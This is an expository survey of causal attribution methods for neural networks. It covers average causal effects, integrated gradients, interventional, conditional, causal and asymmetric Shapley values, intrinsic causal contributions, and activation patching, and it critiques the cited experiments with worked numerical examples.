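Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the bias they have in mind with y = ab, the baseline (2, 2), and the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100). On the straight path from the baseline to (3, 5), b averages 3.5 while a rises by 1, so IG assigns 3.5 to a. On the same path, a averages 2.5 while b rises by 3, so IG assigns 7.5 to b. At (3, 100), a gets 51 and b gets 245.

If a and b both have mean 2 in the data and the reference value is also 2, the ACE of a = 3 is 3 · 2 − 2 · 2 = 2, whatever the value of b.

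| Input (a, b) | Change in y from (2, 2) | IG for a and b | ACE for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 11 | 3.5 and 7.5 | 2 and 6 |
| (3, 100) | 296 | 51 and 245 | 2 and 196 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the IG result misleading. The score for a rises from 3.5 to 51, even though a has the same value and baseline in both inputs and the whole difference in y comes from b.

But a's effect depends on b. Resetting a to 2 lowers the output by 5 at (3, 5) and by 100 at (3, 100). A score for a single input that ignored b would hide this dependence.

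The change in output can be split to show exactly where the methods differ:

ab − 4 = 2(a − 2) + 2(b − 2) + (a − 2)(b − 2)

The first two terms are the ACEs. The last term is the interaction, which is 3 for the first input and 98 for the second. IG gives half of the interaction to each feature, but the ACE leaves it out, so the ACEs don't satisfy completeness. They sum to 8 and 198, while the output changed by 11 and 296.

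The ACE measures what would happen to the mean output if everyone's a became 3, while IG divides the change in output between the baseline and one particular input among that input's features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction and aims for local feature attribution rather than population-level effects, although its method also uses interventions. The ACE is the better choice for a bank that wants to know how its model treats credit scores in general, but an average over other people is of little use to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused.

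### Effects that cancel

Averaging can also cancel an effect completely. Let a and b be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = ab again. Setting a to +1 makes the output b, and setting it to −1 makes the output −b. Both have mean 0, and the same holds for b by symmetry, so every ACE is 0 even though flipping either feature always flips the output. The gradient does show the effect at every input, since ∂y/∂a = b is never 0.

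This contradicts Chattopadhyay and colleagues' claim that their method satisfies the Sensitivity axiom. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) differ only in a and give the outputs 1 and −1, so the axiom requires a non-zero attribution for a. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that using a reference value is enough. It is enough when the feature's effect always has the same sign, but not when the sign depends on another feature.

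One way to keep such features visible is to measure variance instead of the mean. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, score a feature by how much of the variation in the output it accounts for. When the features are independent, the score of feature j is

Σ S_T / |T|, summed over all sets T of features that contain j

where S_T is the share of the output's variance that comes from the features in T acting together, beyond what smaller sets explain, and |T| is the number of features in T. In the example with ±1, neither feature explains any variance alone and the pair explains all of it, so each gets 1/2. The cost is that the score has no sign and applies to the whole dataset. It doesn't show whether a = 1 raises or lowers the output for anyone.

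Saha and colleagues tested their scores by setting the features ranked as unimportant to zero and measuring the change in the output, which should be small. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, the total change was 0.252 for their method, 0.272 for the best competing method and 0.284 for IG. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the corresponding figures were 0.517, 0.548 and 0.573. On synthetic data, their method tied with almost all the others at 0.19. These are modest gains on small tabular datasets, and the comparison did not include ACE.

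### Estimating the average

Computing an interventional expectation directly takes one forward pass per training example for every value v. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that this is slow and that the estimate would have high variance when there are many features. The variance objection is weak, because the standard error of a mean over m sampled rows is the output's standard deviation divided by √m, however many features there are.

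Their shortcut approximates the network around the average input. Let μ be the vector of feature means, with the i-th entry replaced by v, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ. The second-order Taylor expansion is

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ) · (x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

Averaging over the data removes the middle term, because x − μ has mean zero. What remains is

E[y | do(xᵢ = v)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

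The intervention holds xᵢ constant, so all of xᵢ's covariances are 0. The means and covariances of the other features are calculated once from the training data and reused for every v.

The covariance term accounts for features that vary together. For f = x₁x₂x₃, suppose x₂ and x₃ have mean 0 and covariance 0.5. Then f(μ) is 0 for every value v of x₁, which would suggest that x₁ has no effect. The covariance term adds 0.5v, which is the exact answer.

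For a network with many features, the second derivatives are expensive, since H takes about one backward pass per feature. But the estimate needs only the sum, not H itself. Chattopadhyay and colleagues decompose the covariance matrix into its principal directions uᵣ, each scaled by the standard deviation of the data along it, and measure the curvature of f along each direction:

Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ · Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) ≈ Σᵣ [f(μ + εuᵣ) + f(μ − εuᵣ) − 2f(μ)] / ε², with ε = 10⁻⁶

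This shortcut uses only forward passes. For a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), it took 0.04 seconds per computation, compared with 3.04 seconds using exact second derivatives. The two versions of the second-order term agreed almost perfectly, which confirms the shortcut for that term but not that the Taylor estimate is close to the true average.

Last, Chattopadhyay and colleagues fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor, to the expectations computed at evenly spaced values of v. They choose its degree by Bayesian model selection. Integrating the polynomial over the feature's range gives the reference level, and evaluating it at a new v gives the expectation there without running the network again. The fit also gives a predictive variance, and when this is high, they suggest computing the expectation at more values.

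### What happens with ReLU units

The Taylor step assumes smooth activation functions. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its second derivatives are 0 almost everywhere and the covariance term disappears. The estimate becomes f(μ), the output for one artificial input that has v for feature i and the mean for every other feature. This gives the effect on one average applicant, which generally differs from the average effect on all applicants.

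For example, let f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₁ ranges from −1 to 1. The true expectation under do(x₁ = v) is (v + 1)/2, which rises linearly from 0 to 1. The Taylor estimate is ReLU(v), which is 0 for v ≤ 0 and then rises to 1, so it wrongly shows x₁ having no effect in the lower half of its range. At v = 1, the true ACE is 0.5, while the estimate is 0.75.

The finite-difference formula doesn't help, because a step of one millionth rarely crosses a kink. If μ lies exactly on the kink, as it does here at v = 0, the formula returns ε/ε², or one million. A smooth final layer such as a softmax adds some curvature, but the estimate still misses the effect of hidden units that switch on for some applicants and off for others. Averaging over a few hundred sampled rows avoids the problem, and most networks today can process that many in a single batch.

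### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each step of a sequence to the next. Unrolled over time, it is a feedforward network, so the method above still applies as long as the network doesn't take its own outputs as inputs. But a network that predicts a trajectory usually takes each prediction as its next input. An intervention at one step then changes the later inputs, and the covariances in the training data no longer describe those inputs.

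Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this case by simulation:

1. Take a training sequence and keep its inputs before step t.
2. Set the chosen feature to v at step t.
3. Let the network generate the following steps.
4. Repeat for every training sequence, and compute the means and covariances from the results.
5. Enter them in the Taylor formula.

This requires running the network at least once per training sequence for every v, which the Taylor formula was meant to avoid. After those runs, one could simply average the network's outputs.

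To reduce computation, the method uses only inputs from the last τ steps. It takes the matrix of derivatives of the output at time t with respect to the input k steps earlier, and sets τ to the largest k for which the determinant, averaged over the sequences, is non-zero. But inputs from before this cutoff can still affect the output, because the determinant can be zero even when they do. For example, if each step has two inputs and two outputs, and both outputs equal the sum of the inputs, the determinant is 0 although each input affects both outputs.

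### The experiments

The simplest test used the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements of flowers from three species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on it and plotted the ACE curves. Small petals had a positive effect on the output for *setosa*, medium petals on the output for *versicolor*, and large petals on the output for *virginica*. A decision tree trained separately on the same data had matching thresholds for petal width. Because the tree is a different model, this agreement shows that the curves fit the data but is only indirect evidence that they describe the network. Since the hidden units are ReLUs, the curves may also be closer to the network's response to one average flower than to its average response across flowers.

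A simulated task allowed a more direct check. Each sequence had at least ten values. The first three were near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the rest were noise around 0. A small recurrent network (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, with a single hidden neuron) reached 98.94% accuracy, a test error of 0.01059. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then replaced one of the first three values at a time with noise and counted how many predictions changed in a million test sequences.

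| Input | ACE | IG | Changed predictions per million | Test error after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1956 | 0.01068 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01059 |

Replacing the third input changed no predictions, and its average causal effect is 0, but integrated gradients (IG) gives it an attribution of 0.2. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the network ignores this input and that IG failed to show this because the inputs are strongly correlated.

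The table also contains evidence against the ACE. Replacing the first input changed over 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second, and IG ranks the first input highest, while the ACE ranks the second input highest. The test error slightly favours the ACE's order, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of changed predictions. The baseline error matches the share of wrong predictions implied by 98.94% accuracy, but raising that share by 0.00013 would take at least 130 changed predictions in a million, and only nine changed. The two columns must come from different samples or different definitions of error.

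The explanation for IG's score is also doubtful, because IG depends on the network, the input and the baseline, and doesn't use the data distribution after training. The score more likely arises because IG moves all the inputs together from the baseline, and the third input may affect the output at points on the path where the first two are still small. The replacement test wouldn't detect this, because it counts only changes in the predicted class when the other informative inputs are at their full values. Both sets of scores also leave out negative contributions, so the ACE reported as 0 could be negative.

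One realistic test used a recurrent network trained on NASA data to predict flight trajectories, with a lookback of about 20 seconds. In one flight, the runway was slippery and the pilot could not brake in time. For the plane's sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, the ACE scores showed strong effects of pitch, roll, and sideways and forward acceleration over the preceding seven seconds, which agreed with the flight recorder report. The scores for a normal flight showed no such pattern, while the IG maps for the two flights looked alike. Comparing two flights by eye gives only weak evidence, and the network does not necessarily compute its predictions differently for an abnormal flight.

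The last experiment used a network that generates images of digits from ten class variables and ten continuous ones. Its continuous inputs are independent by design, so the method's assumptions hold well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues computed the expectations by sampling instead of using the Taylor formula. Each class variable had a positive effect on the pixels of its digit, one continuous variable controlled rotation, another controlled size, and the rest had no visible effect. Images generated after the same interventions confirmed these effects. The check is partly circular, but it shows that sampled ACEs can describe what a generator's inputs do.

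### Inputs that cause one another

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that no input feature causes another. They defend this assumption with the example of images, where a painter can recolour one patch without changing the neighbouring pixels. Balasubramanian (2022), in *Causal Perspectives in Explaining Neural Network Models*, describes the assumption as often valid.

Independence between inputs is less plausible for an applicant's finances. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) considers an applicant with low income, high expenses and some unsecured debt, whom a network classifies as high risk. In the example, income influences expenses, and through them cashflow and unsecured debt. Income alone then counts as a cause of the classification, because changing it also changes the other three features. If the inputs are treated as independent,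 changing one feature alone does not reverse the decision.

In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), from the group behind ACE, add these indirect effects. Let v* be the reference value of xᵢ, let Z be the features that xᵢ directly causes, and let Z(v) be the values they take under do(xᵢ = v). The two effects are:

direct effect = E[y | do(xᵢ = v, Z = Z(v*))] − E[y | do(xᵢ = v*, Z = Z(v*))]

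indirect effect = E[y | do(xᵢ = v*, Z = Z(v))] − E[y | do(xᵢ = v*, Z = Z(v*))]

The direct effect of xᵢ is the change in the output when xᵢ changes but the features it influences keep their old values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when xᵢ keeps its old value and those features change as they would have in response to xᵢ. In the linear model 3x₁ + 2x₂, if a one-unit increase in x₁ causes x₂ to rise by one unit, the direct effect of that increase is 3 and the indirect effect is 2. The distinction matters for fairness. Reddy and colleagues argue that socioeconomic status should have no direct effect on predicted income, but may have an indirect one through education and job role.

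They describe the total effect as the sum of the two, which is right for the linear model but not in general. Let y = xz, where x causes z and z = x, and move x from 0 to 1. The direct effect is 1 · 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 · 1 = 0, but the total effect is 1. The sum omits the interaction between x and z, just as the ACEs of ab omitted the interaction between a and b.

An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so Reddy and colleagues add them according to a known causal graph. In each training round, they first train the main network, then train it together with the new connections, adding a penalty for predicting the wrong feature values. They compared the total effects in this network with those from four other methods. One was CREDO, the group's earlier method, which trains a network to match effects specified in advance. Another was causal Shapley values, which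 average effects over different sets of simultaneous interventions. The table gives the average root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Dataset | IG | ACE | Causal Shapley values | CREDO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Car fuel consumption | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
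| Proteins in cells | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

On the synthetic data, the new method improved on ACE mainly for a feature with only indirect effects, where the error fell from 0.09 to 0.04. For a feature with only direct effects, the error fell from 0.11 to 0.10. The lung cancer result is less certain because the new method's error varied by 0.33 between runs.

Reddy and colleagues computed the true effects from the data, so the table measures how well each method recovers causal relations in the world, and does not show that ACE misdescribes its network. IG and ACE explain an ordinary network that has no information about those relations, while the new method explains a different network with the causal graph built in. For the cars, the researchers drew the graph themselves and checked its edges with GPT-3.5. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which also requires a causal graph,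 describes its method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and not meant for debugging a model's peculiarities.

Reddy and colleagues also sped up the ACE computation by storing the means and covariances in advance and replacing H with products of first derivatives. On three flight simulation datasets, these changes cut the running time from 64.5, 69 and 176 minutes to 0.004, 1 and 3 minutes. Replacing H is questionable, because first derivatives can be large where the second derivatives are zero. For example, if y = ab and b has mean 2 and variance 1, the ACE of a = 3 relative to a = 2 is 2, but the replacement gives 4.5.

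### Interventions on paths in vision models

ACE treats the network as a single function from inputs to output. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, keep the hidden layers and intervene on the connections between them. Their method works backward from one class:

1. In the last hidden layer, remove each neuron's connection to the class output by setting its weight to 0.
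2. Measure the change in the output, before the softmax, over many images of that class.
3. Use a t-test with a threshold of 0.05 to decide whether the mean change differs from 0. If the output drops significantly, the neuron is critical. If it rises, the neuron is harmful.
4. Move one layer back and repeat, cutting only the connections that lead to critical neurons.

The result is a graph of critical neurons for the class. To explain a single image, the method averages the signals that pass along the connections in this graph and enlarges the average into a map of the image. The interventions select the neurons, but the map shows where those neurons respond, not what would happen if a pixel changed.

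The t-test has limits too. With enough images, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, and testing thousands of neurons at the 0.05 level selects many irrelevant ones by chance.

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the graph depends on how strongly they intervene. In 1000 runs on four ImageNet classifiers, they multiplied the weights by random factors between about 0 and 0.5 instead of removing them. Between 98% and 100% of the selected neurons appeared in every run.

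They also compared their maps with IG, occlusion and other methods. When they added noise to the images, their own maps changed the least, partly because the graph is computed once per class and doesn't change with the image. To test faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with their mean colour and measured how quickly the class probability fell. On small images, their method did better than most and about as well as excitation backprop, a method that traces a class signal backward through the layers. On ImageNet, all the methods were comparable on this test.

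The most direct evidence comes from masking neurons. When Ahmad and colleagues masked less than 20% of a class's critical neurons, starting with those that had the largest effects, accuracy on that class dropped sharply. Even masking half of the critical neurons removed at most 3.8% of the network on average. Masking the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful comparison, but the drop shows that the selected neurons are jointly necessary for recognizing the class.

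## Correlated features and the choice of causal question

The average causal effect describes how a network responds when someone overwrites one of its inputs. It doesn't predict what the network would output if an applicant's circumstances changed, because several inputs could change together. If she earned more, for example, she might also pay off debts and get a better credit score.

Both are causal questions, and they can have different answers for the same network and applicant. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the two questions by giving each feature two variables, its true value in the world and the number entered into the algorithm. These are normally equal, but someone can change the number without changing the world. Much of the debate over which question to ask concerns Shapley values.

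### Shapley values and absent features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. For a network with n features, the features join one at a time in some order, and each gets the change in a value function v when it joins. Averaging over all orders gives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features. Here v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S, so the scores sum to f(x) minus the mean output.

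A network needs a number for every input, so we have to fill in the absent features, R. There are three main ways:

- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]
- causal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Suppose we keep only the applicant's income. The interventional version takes the other features from randomly chosen applicants, and the conditional version takes them from applicants with the same income. The causal version, from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), uses the values the other features would take if we set people's incomes to hers in the real world. Heskes and colleagues call the interventional version "marginal", and others call the conditional version "observational".

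*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the interventional version equals the average of single-baseline Shapley values computed with each row of a dataset as the baseline. For a linear model, one calculation with the dataset's mean as the baseline gives the same result.

### Two identical features

Janzing and colleagues use a small example. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the mean output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

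| Version | Output knowing only x₁ | Output knowing only x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The versions differ only in what x₂ = 1 implies about x₁. In the conditional version, it implies that x₁ is also 1, so x₂ adds 1/2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, an average of 1/4. In the interventional version, x₁ keeps its mean of 1/2 and x₂ never adds anything. In the causal version, setting x₂ changes x₁ only if x₂ causes x₁. If a hidden common cause determines both features, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the scores are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as in the interventional version.

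### Overwriting the inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. They say that to explain an algorithm, we need to know only that its inputs cause its output, not how the features cause one another. They object that conditional values can give credit to a feature that the function ignores, as happens with x₂. Conditional Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom for the value function v, which depends on x₂ through the correlation, but not for f.

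They also tested the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphones. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and the interventional scores came closer to that value. But that formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the test is circular.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for a bank's model. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each version's scores, and reset up to ten features to the mean in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. That ranking suits an applicant who can change one feature without affecting the others,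 which is often unrealistic for finances.

The price of the interventional version is that it runs the network on unrealistic inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, where the method can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. In the two-feature example, it uses the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. That did no harm there, but consider a second network:

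x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

On all the data, x₁ − x₂ is 0, so this network gives the same outputs as the original one. But at (1, 1), its interventional scores are 5.5 and −5 instead of 1/2 and 0. These scores correctly describe what happens when someone overwrites one of the inputs. However, training did not constrain the network's behaviour when x₁ and x₂ differ, and this behaviour would never appear in ordinary use.

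*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default, even though it can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that computes the interventional quantity but fills in absent features only with values that give a realistic input.

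### Conditioning on the features kept

Conditional Shapley values avoid unrealistic inputs, at least when we know the conditional distributions exactly. Both networks above get scores of 1/4 and 1/4 because they give the same outputs on all the data. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional values can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

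Correlation moves credit between features. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, their scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so x₂ and x₃ approach equal credit as ρ approaches 1.

A feature can even get credit without being an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index (BMI) to the explanation but not to the model, BMI got credit and the other features' scores fell. This would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a proxy for an excluded one, such as ethnicity.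 They note that a correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

They recommend conditional scores when the aim is to learn about the world. Using gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. But conditional scores credit a correlated gene whether or not it affects the response, so the ranking gives candidates for further tests and doesn't establish causes. Interventional scores also spread credit across correlated genes when they used a model that keeps such genes together, so changing the model is an alternative to changing the attribution method.

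The conditional distributions are also hard to estimate, since the formula needs one for every set of features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, suppose no two applicants have the same income, debts or credit score. Knowing any one of these then identifies a single applicant, so v(S) equals that applicant's prediction for every non-empty S. Every feature gets the same score, and an account number would too if it were included as a feature. Practical methods therefore smooth the data or assume a distribution, and the scores then depend on that assumption.

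### Using causes among the features

Heskes and colleagues want explanations to include indirect effects. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects rentals. Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree and doesn't use the season. A day in October and a day in December are both 2 degrees colder than the yearly mean, so the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for each. October is normally 2 degrees warmer than the yearly mean and December 8 degrees colder. The table gives the scores for season and temperature. The asymmetric version, described below, adds the season before the temperature.

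| Version | October: season, temperature | December: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0, −200 | 0, −200 |
| Causal | +100, −300 | −400, +200 |
| Asymmetric | +200, −400 | −800, +600 |

The interventional scores are the same on both days. The causal scores differ because the October day was cold for the season and the December day was mild. Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern with boosted decision trees and rental records from Washington, D.C. On two days at about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December, the model predicted 6117 and 6241 rentals. The interventional scores attributed both predictions mostly to temperature, while the causal scores also gave credit to the season. People may find the causal explanations more natural, but Heskes and colleagues leave that question to future user studies. An engineer debugging the model in the simplified example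 would still need to know that it ignores the season.

Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye and colleagues, use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. This restriction breaks the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features that make equal contributions to v. Frye and colleagues argue that when one feature determines another, we may want to credit only the cause.

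In the two-feature example, if x₂ causes x₁, the asymmetric scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, so all the credit goes to a feature that the network doesn't read. *Null importance* (2026) warns that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function, and the set of orders matters as well. Here the zero for x₁ means only that x₁ adds nothing once we know x₂.

Frye and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric value is useful for studying discrimination, but it isn't purely an effect of sex, because the method still conditions on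 observed values and averages over the orders of the first four features. If men in the data are older on average, for example, part of the effect of age can count toward sex.

Asymmetric scores can also change abruptly. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features, x₁ and x₂, is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If we assume that x₁ comes before x₂, even though neither affects the other, the asymmetric scores become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, while the causal scores remain at 1/4 each.

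Both approaches need causal knowledge that users seldom have. Datasets often contain hundreds or thousands of features, and Frye and colleagues call it "exceedingly rare" to know the full causal model. Their method accepts a partial causal order, as does that of Heskes and colleagues, but the latter also requires the user to specify whether the features within each group have a hidden common cause or influence one another. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* notes that when the full causal graph is known, asymmetric scores are the same whether we condition or intervene.

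Attributions also depend on whether the question concerns the network's output or the real outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses do-Shapley values, which measure effects on the real outcome and therefore give no credit to features that the outcome causes. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, even if a diagnostic network relies on that symptom. Causal Shapley values measure effects on the network's output, so they can give the symptom credit.

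### What gradient methods share

The gradient and Integrated Gradients (IG) assign zero attribution to any feature that the network ignores, because the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature is always 0. Interventional Shapley values also assign it zero. For linear models, IG equals the interventional Shapley values if we average it over baselines drawn from the data, as expected gradients does.

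They also share the problem of unrealistic inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the network computes x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). The network behaves exactly like x₁ on all the data, but its gradient is 11 for x₁ and −10 for x₂. The gradient is computed only at the real input, but each partial derivative describes changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which would make them unequal. IG from (0, 0) to (1, 1) follows a path on which the features are always equal and still gives 11 and −10. So a more realistic path doesn't solve the problem if the method takes separate derivatives along it.

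Gradient methods don't need a causal graph, but without one they leave out the effects that pass through other features.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

Causal Shapley values include what a feature passes on to other features, but they don't separate what the feature adds from what it inherits from its own causes. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, illustrate the difference with train delays. If train A is late, it delays train B, which delays train C. The intrinsic contribution of B is only the delay that B itself adds.

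To define it, they give each variable its own independent noise term, which represents everything about the variable that its causes don't determine. Saha and colleagues apply the idea to the features of a neural network. By substituting the causal equations into one another, they write every feature, and therefore the network's output Ŷ, as a function of the noise terms U₁, …, Uₚ. For a set I of features, let

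φ(I) = Var(E[Ŷ | U_I]) / Var(Ŷ)

which is the share of the output's variance that the noise terms in I explain. The intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) of feature j, given I, is φ(I ∪ {j}) − φ(I). One version averages this over all orders, as the Shapley value does. Saha and colleagues add another that averages only over orders in which causes come before effects. In both versions the contributions sum to 1.

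Suppose a network predicts C's delay using only B's delay, which is A's delay plus a delay of B's own. If A's delay has variance 9 and B's own delay has variance 4, the ICC gives A 9/13 of the credit, or 69%, and B 31%. Intervening on the network's inputs would give B all the credit. If we apply causal Shapley values to variance instead of the output, A gets 35% and B 65%. Janzing and colleagues argue that each notion of influence is legitimate for a different purpose. They note that the driver of a bank's money transporter could have a large effect on the bank's revenue by stealing the money, but economists explaining past revenue would count this only if such thefts happened with some regularity.

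The result depends on which causes are in the model. If the dataset contained only B's delay, B would get all the credit, including the part it inherited from A. The result can also depend on mechanisms that can't be identified from the data. Suppose X and N are independent fair coins. If Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, X contributes half of Y's one bit of uncertainty. If Y is a copy of N, X contributes nothing. The joint distribution of X and Y is the same in both cases.

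Saha and colleagues handle this by restricting the possible mechanisms. They assume that the features have no hidden common causes and that the function from noise to features is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. They then train a causal normalizing flow, an invertible network that generates realistic features from random noise while following a given causal graph. They prove that any two such flows that match the data give the same ICC. The assumptions rule out the coin example. They also rule out exact copies such as x₁ = x₂, because an exact copy has no noise of its own.

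To estimate φ(I), they use a method by Jansen:

1. Draw two batches of noise, M and N.
2. Make a third batch, Q, with the noise terms in I from N and the rest from M.
3. Pass all three batches through the flow and then through the network being explained.
4. Compute half the mean squared difference between the outputs for N and Q. Because these batches share only the noise in I, this estimates the variance that I leaves unexplained.
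5. Subtract the result from the total variance and divide by the total variance.

The network's inputs are realistic if the flow is accurate. The version restricted to causal orders doesn't need the flow, because knowing the noise terms of a feature and of all its causes is then equivalent to knowing their values, which are in the data. It still needs a correct causal graph.

The experiments provide limited evidence. On synthetic data, both versions gave almost no credit to a feature W. Saha and colleagues expected this because the true outcome depends on W only through two other features. But if W causes those features, its noise should affect the output through them, and W should receive credit. A score near zero makes sense only if W has little variation of its own or is an effect of those features rather than a cause.

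Saha and colleagues' method did slightly better than IG in the zeroing test described earlier. But that test overwrites inputs, so it doesn't check whether the method correctly separated a feature's own variation from the variation it inherited.

On COMPAS, most other methods attributed little to recidivism and more to the number of prior offences. The ICC ranked recidivism first when averaged over causal orders and second when averaged over all orders. To investigate, Saha and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each feature. The classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.8972 for age, 0.8964 for recidivism and 0.8912 for prior offences. These scores differ very little, and they measure how well each feature predicts the label by itself, not how much the original network's output depends on it.

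## Interventions on neurons, attention heads and layers

An intervention can also replace the activation of a component inside the network. The right attribution for input features could depend on unknown causal relations in the world, but this problem doesn't arise for components, because the weights specify how each one influences the others. However, the other components respond to the intervention, and their response can hide what the altered component contributed.

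### Replacing an activation

A common test prompt for language models is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). To measure how much one attention head contributes to the answer:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, and store those activations too. This is the corrupted run.
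3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the head's activation with its value from the corrupted run.
4. Recompute every later component that depends on the head.
5. Compare the output with that of the clean run.

The usual metric for the comparison is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" before the softmax minus its score for "John". If it falls from 3 to 1, the head's effect is 2 logits. A different metric or corrupted prompt can change the ranking of the heads.

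This procedure is called activation patching. Arora and colleagues call it an interchange intervention and also define a soft version that mixes the component's own value with the value from the other run.

Patching works in two directions, which can give different results for the same component. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the component's usual value. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer.

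Ablation aims to remove a component's information about the prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resampled ablation with its value on a randomly drawn prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They use pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single detail. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing it with v has the dose

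λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

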